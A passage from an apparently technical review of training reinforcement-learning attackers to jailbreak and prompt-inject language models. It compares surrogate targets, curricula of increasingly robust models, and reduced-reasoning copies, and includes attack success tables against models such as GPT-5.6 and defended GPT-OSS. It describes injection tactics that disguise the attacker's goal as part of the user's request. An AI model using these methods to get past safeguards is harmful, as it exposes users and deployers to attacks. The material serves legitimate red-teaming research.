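FIR also doesn't measure the quantities that matter most for transfer. Prompts B and C count as inverses even though neither beats the target, so they are not evidence about containment. And if every prompt beats a copy and all the weaker ones, that copy's FIR is zero, even if attacks that beat it almost never work on the target. A developer can measure these quantities directly by counting how many attacks that beat the target fail on the chosen copy, and how many that beat the copy succeed on the target.

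Any such rate measured only once, on a fixed set of prompts, goes out of date as training changes what the attacker writes. Measuring it again on the attacker's recent attempts would catch some of the change in the rate.

### How much the surrogate reward helped

Auto-RT's main experiments cover 16 open models. Liu and colleagues trained on half of the requests in the standard part of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and tested on the other half. They also tested early termination and the surrogate reward separately. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for five targets and the average over all 16. In few-shot sampling, a model writes strategies from four examples without training.

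| Target | Few-shot sampling | Plain RL | RL with early termination | RL with surrogate reward | RL with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 20.80 | 17.80 | 22.92 | 35.20 | 55.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.64 | 6.15 | 7.38 | 25.30 | 48.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.84 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 8.20 | 13.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.42 | 14.55 | 15.00 | 14.60 | 15.00 |
| R2D2 | 27.18 | 8.60 | 9.07 | 9.80 | 12.45 |
| Average of 16 | 21.30 | 21.75 | 24.67 | 29.18 | 38.38 |

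On its own, the surrogate reward raised success on 15 of the 16 targets, by 7.4 percentage points on average. Success was measured on the targets themselves, so these results show that training against a degraded copy can carry over. The gain on Llama 2 7B is the most relevant to sparse rewards, since plain reinforcement learning had almost no success there. Early termination alone added 2.9 points, but the two together added 16.6, more than the sum of their separate gains.

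The benefit varied greatly between targets. On Llama 3 8B, all four training methods finished between 14.55% and 15.00%, so the weakened copy made no real difference. On four targets, adding the surrogate reward to early termination left the score unchanged to two decimal places.

These scores are hard to read as ordinary success rates because Liu and colleagues average only the 100 strategies that did best on the test requests, out of as many as 9,000 sampled. A developer who had to choose strategies before seeing the test results would do worse. This scoring also favours methods whose strategies vary widely in quality, and Auto-RT's varied more than those of plain reinforcement learning.

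The surrogate reward may have narrowed the search. On 11 of the 16 targets, the surrogate reward alone produced strategies that were more similar in meaning than those from plain reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the attacker were settling on a few approaches that reliably beat the copy. Liu and colleagues, who measured this similarity, concluded instead that both components increase diversity.

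In another test, Liu and colleagues defended each target against the strategies from the first round and then attacked it again. They say the surrogate reward mattered more than early termination in this test, but each averaged 38.3% when used alone, compared with 16.0% for plain reinforcement learning.

The clearest failure was against R2D2, a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers hardened by training it against attacks. Few-shot sampling reached 27.18% against it, more than twice the full method's 12.45%. This shows that R2D2 had weaknesses that training with the copy didn't lead the attacker to, though Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign of how good R2D2's defences are. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, also beat Auto-RT in the first round, averaging 55.23% over the 16 models. Once the targets had defences against its first attacks, AutoDAN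 fell to 17.88%, compared with 38.19% for Auto-RT.

Liu and colleagues also tried two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and treated their weights as unavailable. They weakened each model by putting examples in its context instead of fine-tuning a copy. The full method reached 14.88% on Llama 3 70B and 14.47% on Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 4.99% and 4.53% for plain reinforcement learning. This suggests a developer may be able to make a useful surrogate without access to the weights. But the full method also includes early termination, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the surrogate reward alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the weakened model.

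Liu and colleagues published a later version at the ICLR conference in 2026. In its abstract, they keep FIR, rename early termination "Dynamic Strategy Pruning" and report an improvement of "up to 16.63%". In the 2025 results, 16.63 percentage points is the average gain over plain reinforcement learning, and the largest gain is 42 points, on Gemma 2 2B. The repeated figure suggests that the 2026 headline result comes from the same experiments.

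### Training on a series of copies

Jailbreak-R1 uses its copies one at a time, from the least robust to the most robust. Guo and colleagues say they departed from Auto-RT's design partly because testing each attempt on one model instead of two saves computation. Other projects build a series from different models. *GPT-Red* describes training against a suite of earlier defenders, and Yin and colleagues move the attacker through successively more robust models.

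Guo and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,000 example jailbreaks with reasoning about how to construct them. In a warm-up stage, the attacker practises on 1,000 goals and earns reward for attacks that stick to the goal and differ from one another, whether or not they would work. It then trains by GRPO against the degraded copies on 5,000 further goals, which are divided into three parts, with one copy for each part.

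Guo and colleagues make the copies by fine-tuning a model on 100 harmful questions and answers. They train the weakest copy for three passes through the data, the middle copy for two and the strongest for one. With eight examples per update, the strongest copy is only about 13 small updates away from the original model. It may therefore resist attacks in much the same way as the original, which would help attacks trained on the copy transfer to the original.

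An attack that fails on the current copy earns 0, and one that succeeds earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 for being different from the rest of its group of six. The bonus keeps rewards unequal even when all six attacks succeed, so the attacker can keep learning after it has mastered a copy. When all six fail, they all earn 0 and the attacker has no difference in reward to learn from, so the first copy has to be weak.

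The reward depends only on the copies, so an attack that beats a copy gets the same reward whether or not it would also beat the original. The design therefore relies entirely on surrogate precision staying high. Moving to a more robust copy may help, because attacks that worked only on the weaker one are no longer rewarded. But training never penalises an attack that beats all three copies and fails on the original.

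Guo and colleagues tested the attacker on HarmBench against eight models. For each model, the table shows the attacker's success rate and the highest rate among seven other attack methods, both in per cent.

| Model | Jailbreak-R1 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 49.0 |
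| Llama3-8B | 58.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 36.0 | 25.0 |

Jailbreak-R1 scored highest on all eight. Its scores on Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B are far above Auto-RT's 13.50% and 15.00%, but the two projects measured different things. Auto-RT applies one general strategy to many requests, while Jailbreak-R1 writes a new attack for each request. They also used different judges.

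These results are harder to use as evidence about degraded copies, because Guo and colleagues don't name the model they degraded for the main run. If it was one of the four open models in the table, its row measures transfer from a copy to the original and the other rows measure transfer to different models, but readers can't tell which row is which. The closed models were almost certainly not the source of the copies, so success against them suggests that the attacker learned something fairly general. Some of that skill may have come from the jailbreak examples used before reinforcement learning. When Guo and colleagues left out that stage, the average success rate fell from about 65% to 56%.

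The test may also be easier than it looks, because 397 of the training goals came from HarmBench and the attacker may have practised on some of the requests in its test. All eight models are now old, so high success against them doesn't show that the method would begin to work against a current frontier model.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the finished attacker further against a specific target model. Training against Llama2-7B raised success against that model by 3.8% and also helped against Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but success against Llama3-8B fell by 4.3%. These changes are small, but they suggest that training against one model can make an attacker worse against another, even one from the same family.

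### What the curriculum test leaves unproved

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the series of copies was necessary by training the warmed-up attacker directly against the undegraded model. The attacker's reward never rose steadily, as it did with the three copies.

Training on the copies solved the sparse-reward problem, but one reward curve measures success against the weakened copies and the other measures success against the original. The curve for the copies would be higher even if the attackers were equally good, because the copies are easier to beat. It could also climb while success against the original stayed flat, if the attacker were learning to exploit weaknesses that the original doesn't share.

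Guo and colleagues measured attackers from successive stages of training and found that success rates generally rose, so training on the copies probably helped compared with stopping after the warm-up. That comparison doesn't show whether the final attacker was better than one trained directly on the original for the same number of steps. Finding out would require testing the final attacker from each run against the original model, on requests that neither attacker has seen.

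The order and number of copies are also untested. An attacker trained only on the strongest copy might do just as well, because it may already succeed against that copy often enough to get a training signal. The weakest copy might even teach the attacker habits that it then has to unlearn, as happened in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph puzzle when the practice graphs were too easy. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang et al., 2025) gives some general support for gradual difficulty. It solved a series of jailbreak problems from easy to hard and improved success rates by 20% to 30% over existing methods on models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Auto-RT's results on 16 targets are stronger evidence for degraded copies in particular, because they measure success on the target itself after training with and without the surrogate reward.

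## Training on a series of stronger targets

Researchers who can't make a degraded copy of the target usually have to train the attacker on different models. In October 2025, Wen and colleagues introduced RL-Hammer, which trains the attacker on an easy model and the target at the same time. *PISmith*, from March 2026, drops the easy model and tries to make the attacker learn more from the few attacks that succeed on the target. *Climbing the Hill*, from September 2026, trains the attacker on one model after another, each more robust than the last.

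### An easy model alongside the target

Wen and colleagues chose joint training because training on an easy model first and a harder one later failed. An attacker trained against Llama-3-8B-Instruct earned almost no reward when switched to GPT-4o, even with further training. They concluded that it had overfitted to the easy model. They also noticed that an attacker partway through training on an easy model sometimes wrote attacks that worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended model. Joint training can reward such an attack as soon as it appears, whereas in sequential training the attacker may stop producing it before the switch to the harder target.

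To test the idea, they compared joint training with training on the robust model alone, which gave rewards close to zero throughout. In the joint run, the reward on the easy model rose first, the reward on the robust model followed, and both ended high. Partial credit for beating only one of the models also helped. Without it, the attacker learned much more slowly and ended up considerably weaker. Even a small penalty for moving away from the starting model held the attacker back, so they removed that penalty from GRPO.

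Wen and colleagues also compared their attackers with Jailbreak-R1, which Guo and colleagues had trained on degraded copies. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 9.6% of requests against GPT-4o and 1.0% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet with one attempt each, and on 47.1% and 2.9% with ten. RL-Hammer reached 99.0% and 97.1%. Jailbreak-R1 had not been trained against either model, so the comparison is more informative about the value of training on the real target than about the value of an easy model.

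The easy model helps only while the attacker is still learning to beat it. Once every attempt in a group beats the easy model, an attempt earns 1 if it also beats the target and 1 − α if it doesn't. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, these rewards produce the same advantages as 1 and 0 would, so the attacker is in effect training on the target alone. If none of its attempts beat the target, they all earn the same reward, and the attacker again has no reward signal to learn from.

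*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs that ended this way. Both used RL-Hammer to test a defence that controls how much a model attends to untrusted text. One attacker finished training with a 98.4% success rate against the easy model, an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, and 3.2% against the defended version. In a similar experiment with Llama models, the rates were 100% and 0%.

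For GPT-5, Wen and colleagues added GPT-5-mini to the training targets, and the attacker reached a 72% success rate against GPT-5. An attacker trained with GPT-5-mini but without GPT-5 scored 0% against GPT-5. They report no run that trained on GPT-5 without GPT-5-mini, so it's unclear whether the smaller model was necessary. It may not have been very useful as an intermediate target, because the attacker that scored 72% against GPT-5 scored only 29% against GPT-5-mini. In at least 43 of the 100 test cases, it beat GPT-5 but not GPT-5-mini.

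### Learning from rare successes

In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues suggest that an undefended model and a strongly defended one may give the attacker mismatched signals. This could happen with RL-Hammer's reward, which Wen and colleagues describe as the share of models that an attack beats. With two models, an attack that beats only the target earns half a point, the same as one that beats only the easier model. Attacks that beat only the easier model are more common, so training can mostly reinforce attacks that fail on the target, as with Auto-RT's reward.

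Yin and colleagues train on the target alone, relying on PISmith's bonus for varied wording and its extra weight on rare successes. The bonus switches off once the wording is varied enough, because otherwise the attacks could degenerate into random text. The extra weight multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt by

γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5

where r̄ is the group's success rate. The multiplier approaches 5 when successes are very rare and falls to 1 once half the attempts succeed.

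For example, in a group of 15 (the size used in *PISmith*) with one success, ordinary GRPO gives the success an advantage of 3.74 and each of the 14 failures −0.27, so the advantages sum to zero. The multiplier of 4.47 raises the success's advantage to 16.7 and leaves the failures' advantages unchanged.

Most of the improvement depends on the bonus for variety. On the 13 benchmarks where plain GRPO averaged an ASR@1 of 5%, the multiplier alone reached 9%, the bonus alone 57%, and the two together 87%. An attacker that has stopped exploring finds few successes, so giving those successes more weight doesn't help much.

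RL-Hammer averaged an ASR@1 of 48% and an ASR@10 of 70% on the same benchmarks, while PISmith's ASR@10 was 100%. The gap was especially wide on a set of questions about long texts, where RL-Hammer had an ASR@1 of 1% and PISmith 61%. The two were much closer on InjecAgent, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used. Both almost always beat Meta-SecAlign-8B, and against GPT-5-nano RL-Hammer scored 86% and PISmith 95%. RL-Hammer used about 30,000 training queries, compared with PISmith's 15,000, but half of RL-Hammer's went to an undefended open model that researchers can run themselves.

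None of this tests the mismatch directly, because PISmith both leaves out the easy model and changes the training algorithm, and Yin and colleagues report no run that combines the new algorithm with an easy model. RL-Hammer still did far better than plain GRPO, so the easy model probably helped more than it hurt, although RL-Hammer's other changes may account for part of its lead.

*PISmith* also rules out training from easy to hard, arguing that the target's defences determine the task's difficulty and that researchers can't easily adjust them. For *Climbing the Hill*, a team with some of the same researchers adjusted the difficulty by changing the target.

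### How often a group of attempts is useful

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues start by working out how often a group of attempts can teach the attacker anything. Suppose that a single attempt at some task succeeds with probability s, and that the attacker makes K independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − s)^K, and all of them succeed with probability s^K. The probability that the group contains both successes and failures is therefore

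1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

They call such a group informative. Because s varies by task, they average this probability over the training tasks to get the expected share of informative groups.

If s is 0.1% on every task and K is 15, only 1.5% of groups are informative. The share rises to 14% when s is 1% and 79% when s is 10%. It peaks when s is 50% and falls back to 14% when s is 99%. When s is very small, the share is close to K × s, so doubling the group size nearly doubles it, but each group needs twice as many queries.

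Much of the benefit of an easier first model comes from the steep start of this curve. When s rises from 0.1% to 1%, the attacker still fails 99 times in 100, but the training algorithm has about nine times as many groups to learn from.

### Choosing the next target

After each stage, Yin and colleagues freeze the attacker and use the training tasks to measure its success rate against each candidate for the next stage. They choose the most robust model that the attacker beats at least occasionally, and go straight to the final target if it qualifies. The attacker then trains against the chosen model, and the process repeats until the attacker has trained on the final target. If no candidate qualifies, the procedure fails and the researchers need to find other models.

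In theory, a stage should begin only once the share of informative groups exceeds some threshold. In practice, they accept any success rate above zero, without setting a threshold or estimating the share. The check takes 1,800 queries for ten attempts on each of 180 tasks, whereas a training stage on those tasks would take 27,000 with PISmith's default settings.

Yin and colleagues tried four sequences of target models. The attacker was always Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, and each stage used PISmith's algorithm. They trained the attacker on the 180 GitHub cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, and tested it on all 560 cases, which also cover shopping and daily life. The table gives ASR@1 and ASR@10 in per cent.

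| Training | Against GPT-5.6-Luna | Against GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the tested model | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL-Hammer, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the easy model | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4 / 1.4 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3 / 87.5 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 0.9 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6 / 93.8 | 18.3 / 45.0 |

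All four sequences go from a less robust model to a more robust one, but two produce attacks that rarely succeed. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano lowers ASR@10 against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4% (eight of 560 cases). Leaving out Luna lowers ASR@10 against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%.

The pre-stage results against Terra help explain why Luna was needed. Training on GPT-5-nano alone produced no successes in 1,800 attempts, but ASR@1 rose to 1.9% and ASR@10 to 6.1% after also training on Luna.

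If those successes had been spread evenly over the tasks, a 1.9% success rate would have produced an ASR@10 of 1 − 0.981^10, or about 17.5%. The actual figure was 6.1%, or 11 of the 180 tasks. The attacker succeeded about 34 times in all, so it won roughly three in ten attempts on those 11 tasks and none on the other 169. This concentration reduces the share of groups that are informative for training. About 6% of groups of 15 would be informative, plus any from tasks where the attacker's chances were too small to show up in ten attempts, compared with about a quarter if the successes had been spread evenly.

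This makes ASR@10 a better guide than ASR@1 to whether a stage can start. ASR@10 estimates how many groups of ten contain at least one success, and almost all of those groups are informative unless the attacker is already very good. About one such group in 16 was enough for training on Terra to succeed. The attacker also improved on shopping and daily-life tasks, which it had never trained on.

Zero successes in 1,800 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, up to 2.5% of groups of 15 could still be informative. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra seems to have found a few successes during training. Afterwards it won about 22 of 1,800 attempts on the training tasks, all on four tasks. An attacker that goes from 0 to 22 successes has probably learned something, although Yin and colleagues write that this stage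 never had a learning signal to start from. A longer run might have improved it further. The attacker that also trained on Luna had an extra stage of training, and Yin and colleagues report no two-stage run of the same total length, so some of its advantage may come from more training rather than from Luna in particular.

No pre-stage figures have been published for the other contrast, between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano as the first model. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to Luna blocking nearly all the attacks from the first-stage attacker, but they name GPT-5-nano as the model that attacker had trained on. They almost certainly mean GPT-4o-mini, because they are explaining the GPT-4o-mini result, and the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano later reached 87.5% against Luna.

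GPT-5-nano may have been the better starting point because it is harder to attack. In *PISmith*, attackers trained the same way on another benchmark, AgentDojo, reached an ASR@10 of 78% against GPT-4o-mini and 38% against GPT-5-nano. But GPT-5-nano is also closer in generation to the GPT-5.6 models, so it may share more of their weaknesses. Two starting models are too few to separate these explanations.

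It's also unclear whether the most robust model that passes the test is the best choice. Following the rule means choosing a model that the attacker beats once in 1,800 attempts over a less robust one that it beats once in ten, even though the first would give the attacker very few informative groups. Choosing the more robust model may save a stage or waste one, and the four sequences don't include a comparison that would show which.

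The test's one unchecked prediction is that training against GPT-5.6-Sol should work, which Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to try. The attacker trained on Terra had an ASR@1 of 7.9% and an ASR@10 of 16.7% against Sol on the GitHub tasks, both well above the rates that preceded the successful stage on Terra.

### What the attacker learned from each model

Yin and colleagues show what each attacker wrote for the same task. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini tried to cancel the user's request and replace it. That approach works on a weak model, but developers train robust models to reject text that openly contradicts the user. The other attackers left the user's request in place and made their own goal look like part of it. The later attackers were also less forceful.

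This could explain why success on GPT-4o-mini didn't carry over. As in the graph puzzle of Prakash and Buvanesh, training that was too easy may have taught a habit that fails on harder cases. But one example per attacker can't show how common each style was. Yin and colleagues could have tested whether style was the problem by classifying a few hundred attacks and comparing each style's success rate on Luna.

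Training against GPT-4o-mini may also have reinforced an existing style more than it taught a new one. Every attacker received the same fixed instructions, which already encouraged a confrontational, urgent tone. Yin and colleagues say that these instructions didn't prescribe a strategy and that the later attackers' behaviour came from training. That seems right for the later attackers, which moved away from this tone. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini didn't need to change, because the confrontational style was already earning rewards.

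The attacker couldn't easily unlearn the style on Luna either. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO doesn't make any of them less likely, so a useless habit persists. PISmith's bonus for variety can weaken the habit, but it doesn't show the attacker which alternative would work.

Another way to deal with bad habits is to reset the attacker between stages. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single target that becomes steadily more robust. It periodically fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from its original weights. The aim is to find a wide variety of attacks, and the hardened target gives the new attacker no reward for repeating old ones. The variety of attacks grew for about five rounds and then levelled off.

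To test whether this helped, Yun and colleagues hardened one model with attacks from their method and another with attacks from the same training algorithm run against a fixed target. Their method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model hardened with fixed-target attacks. The fixed-target attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model hardened with theirs. Changing the target added only about 6% to the training time.

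Resets work in this setting because a fresh attacker can still make progress on each hardened target. The targets were open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the reply was to be harmful, so even failed attacks could get different scores. A fresh attacker gets no reward against GPT-5.6-Terra, so the attacker has to start with what it learned from earlier models, including any bad habits. One compromise would be to keep the weights but add a new training target whenever the attacks become too similar, though none of these projects tried it.

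### Evidence from other attackers and benchmarks

RL-Hammer's score of 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna doesn't hold in every setting. When Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker jointly on Luna and GPT-OSS-20B, it reached 36% against Luna on InjecAgent. Their attacker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Qwen3-4B, and they used a different easy model. InjecAgent is also simpler than AgentDyn, since the agent has only two tools to choose from. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's first tool call named the tool the attacker wanted.

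Any of these differences could explain the result. If the choice of easy model was responsible, joint training in *Climbing the Hill* may have failed for the same reason as starting with GPT-4o-mini: the easy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was too easy or too different from Luna. Training jointly on GPT-5-nano and Luna would test this directly. It would also show whether the attacker needs to train against the models one after another, or just needs a suitable easier model at some point.

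Other results from Shilov and colleagues fit the idea that training on an intermediate target can help. They trained attackers against three versions of GPT-OSS-20B: one undefended, one defended with SecAlign, and one with their own, stronger defence. At medium reasoning effort, the attacker trained on the SecAlign version beat the strongest version in 10.0% of tests, compared with 5.0% for the attacker trained on the undefended version and 2.6% for the one trained directly on the strongest version. Shilov and colleagues think sparse rewards held back the attacker trained directly on the strongest version.

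The order reversed when the models ran at low reasoning effort. Direct training produced enough successes to learn from and reached 36%, compared with 26% for the attacker trained on SecAlign. The group formula would predict this. Training on another model first helps an attacker that would otherwise earn almost no reward, but it may waste time if the target already provides a usable signal. Shilov and colleagues didn't go on to train the SecAlign attacker against the strongest version, which would have been the next step in a curriculum. At medium effort, that attacker would have started from a 10.0% success rate, about five times the rate that was enough for Terra.

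Most of the evidence so far for choosing intermediate models carefully comes from the four sequences in *Climbing the Hill*. All four used the same small attacker and only OpenAI models as training targets. A more capable attacker might occasionally beat Luna without training on weaker models first, and so need fewer stages, or it might be less likely to overfit to a weak model's quirks.

Yin and colleagues tested two of their finished attackers on AgentDojo without further training. The attacker trained on Luna had an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna, and the one trained on Terra had 29.9% against Terra, so what the attackers learned was useful beyond AgentDyn. The researchers didn't test the attackers from the two failed sequences on AgentDojo, so the evidence that changing the intermediate model makes such a large difference comes only from AgentDyn.

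They also report no repeated training runs, and the same set-up can give quite different results. Shilov and colleagues trained two attackers in the same way against a version of Llama-3.3-70B defended with SecAlign. One finished with a training success rate of 53.6% and the other with 87.2%. A difference this large could easily account for the improvement against Luna from 87.5% to 93.8% after the stage on Terra. The gap between 1.4% and 87.5% is much harder to explain by chance, but chance can't be ruled out. When a stage depends on successes in only a few tasks, one run may produce them early and improve quickly while another stalls.

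## The same model given less computation

A different model may not share the target's weaknesses, so choosing an intermediate model is partly guesswork. A developer can try to avoid this problem by training the attacker against the target itself, run with less computation, such as less search or reasoning. This surrogate has the same weights as the target, but it's useful only if it is easier to attack than the full target and the attacks that beat it still work when the computation is restored.

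### KataGo with less search

The most thorough test of this idea comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The latest version at the time played like a weak professional without search and was stronger than any human with more than 128 visits.

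The attacker started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues trained it against a sequence of 28 opponents. The first 11 were checkpoints, versions of KataGo saved at successive points in its training, playing without search. The other 17 were the latest checkpoint with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits to 131,072. The attacker moved on to the next opponent once it won more than 50% of its games against those without search, or more than 75% against those that searched.

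The finished attacker beat the latest version at every level of search in the table, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

| Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Much of the attacker's skill carried over to a target using ten million visits, 76 times the most it had trained against. Low-search games also took little computation. Training the attacker used 14% as much computation as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because the high-search games late in the curriculum took so much computation.

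Success against a model without search can be a poor predictor of success against the same model with search. An earlier attacker, trained only against opponents that didn't search, won 99.9% of games against the latest version of KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, and by 32 visits it could no longer win. Some of this drop came from the attacker's own planning, which assumed that KataGo wouldn't search. When the attacker simulated the search correctly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

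Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker in the table learned a different trick by training against that version. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. This attacker won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits with the rule in place. KataGo's network misjudges these positions so badly that its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until shortly before the capture.

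Training against more search seems to have taught the attacker to set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared games won by an earlier version, which had trained against at most 256 visits, with games that the final version won against 10 million visits. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the capture. The average was 6.4 for the earlier version and 8.4 for the final one. Perhaps only deep traps work against that much search, which would make the winning games a biased sample, but Wang and colleagues think this explains little of the increase because the final attacker won most of its games.

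More search corrected many of KataGo's mistakes. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600. But in five positions from games that the final attacker won against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

### Defended and different Go programs

Later work found that beating a program at low search is a less reliable guide to beating it at higher search once the program has defences. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the ring attack, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three.

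Against the program that had gone through the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It had learned to win at low search sooner than the original attacker did against undefended KataGo, but then stalled. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. Since the target's weights were the same in both cases, whether an attack still works when the target searches more must depend on the attack as well as the target. The other defences also failed at 65,536 visits: attackers won 56% of games against a KataGo version trained on ring positions and 78% against the program with the new type of network.

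Attacks carried over much less well to programs with different weights. Wang and colleagues' finished attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Tseng and colleagues report that it won 2.5% of games against their program with the new type of network. These figures probably understate how much the programs share the weakness, because the attacker still planned as if it were playing KataGo. A human expert who studied its games used the same strategy to beat Leela Zero, so Leela Zero had the weakness even though the attacker rarely exploited it.

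### What reasoning effort changes

For language models, the closest equivalent to limiting search is lowering the reasoning effort, which is a much less precise control. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that lowering effort hardly changed how long two models reasoned about arithmetic problems. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 never reasoned at low effort and reasoned on only about a fifth of prompts at the highest setting. A low-effort copy may therefore reason much less than the target or almost as much.

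More effort can also make a model fail at tasks it solved with less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes a model that solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. All eight models in the study also lost some tasks between their lowest and highest effort settings on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The study did not test attacks. If attacks behave similarly, some will work only at higher effort, and containment will fail for a low-effort surrogate.

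Yin and colleagues trained their GPT-5.6-Terra attacker at medium effort, then tested it at three effort levels. Its ASR@10 on AgentDyn was 48.4% at low effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. The gap between low and high is about 27 of the 560 cases, and the pattern isn't consistent, since ASR@1 on the GitHub cases was highest at high effort. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) similarly found that fixed jailbreaks worked about equally well on GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort.

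The attacks carry over well between effort settings, which is useful to a developer who needs a surrogate. But low-effort Terra is hardly easier to beat, so a new attacker might still get no reward from it. The test can't settle this because it used an attacker already trained at medium effort, and low-effort Terra could have weaknesses that this attacker never learned to exploit.

Lowering a model's reasoning effort can provide a first reward signal for training attacks. Shilov and colleagues found that a benchmark's standard injections succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B in 8 of 100 cases at low effort and in none at medium effort.

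### Training at one effort and testing at another

Shilov and colleagues also trained attackers at each effort level and tested them at both. They used RL-Hammer, which pairs the main target with an easier model. The table shows success rates in per cent on 100 test goals. Column headings give the training effort, then the test effort.

| Main target | Low, low | Low, medium | Medium, low | Medium, medium |
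|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98 | 47 | 98 | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 82 | 66 | 74 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security | 36 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 40 | 36 | – | – |

Low-effort training carried over well for Luna and the SecAlign version. For the version with Heads of Security, it solved the sparse-reward problem only at low effort. The attacker's success rate reached 40% in low-effort training but was only 4% in tests at medium effort. That 4% is still above the pre-stage success rate that was enough for Terra, so further training at medium effort might have worked.

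A target's low-effort copy was not always a better surrogate than a different version of the model. Against the SecAlign version at medium effort, the attacker trained on its low-effort copy scored 66%, compared with 46% for the best attacker trained on another main target. Against the version with Heads of Security, the attacker trained on its low-effort copy scored only 4%, while attackers trained on the SecAlign version scored 9% and 10%.

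The first row of the table is harder to interpret because the easier models differed, as Shilov and colleagues warn. The attacker that trained at low effort was paired with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The one that trained at medium effort was paired with low-effort GPT-OSS-20B, so it practised on the same model at both low and medium effort. Its 95% result shows that this combination can work, but we can't tell whether the low-effort copy helped because there was no run without it.

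Three other attackers also used low-effort GPT-OSS-20B as their easier model, with a more robust main target, also run at low effort. None trained on any model at medium effort, yet they beat undefended GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort in 82%, 87% and 97% of tests, compared with the 47% in the table. One explanation is that an attacker paired with Llama could earn full reward from attacks that work only at low effort, whereas training with a more robust model rewarded attacks that also work when the target reasons more. A low-effort copy may therefore be more useful when paired with a harder model than with another easy one.

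### When the same attacks meet other models

Three attackers had trained on versions of GPT-OSS-20B at low effort. Shilov and colleagues had each one write 100 attacks, then tried the same attacks on models that the attackers had never trained against. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three attackers, in per cent.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
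| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0–1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4 | 0–3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28–45 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59–69 | 72–91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 24–75 |

Two further models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, have no effort setting. The attacks succeeded 6% to 43% of the time on GPT-4o and 54% to 90% on GPT-4o-mini.

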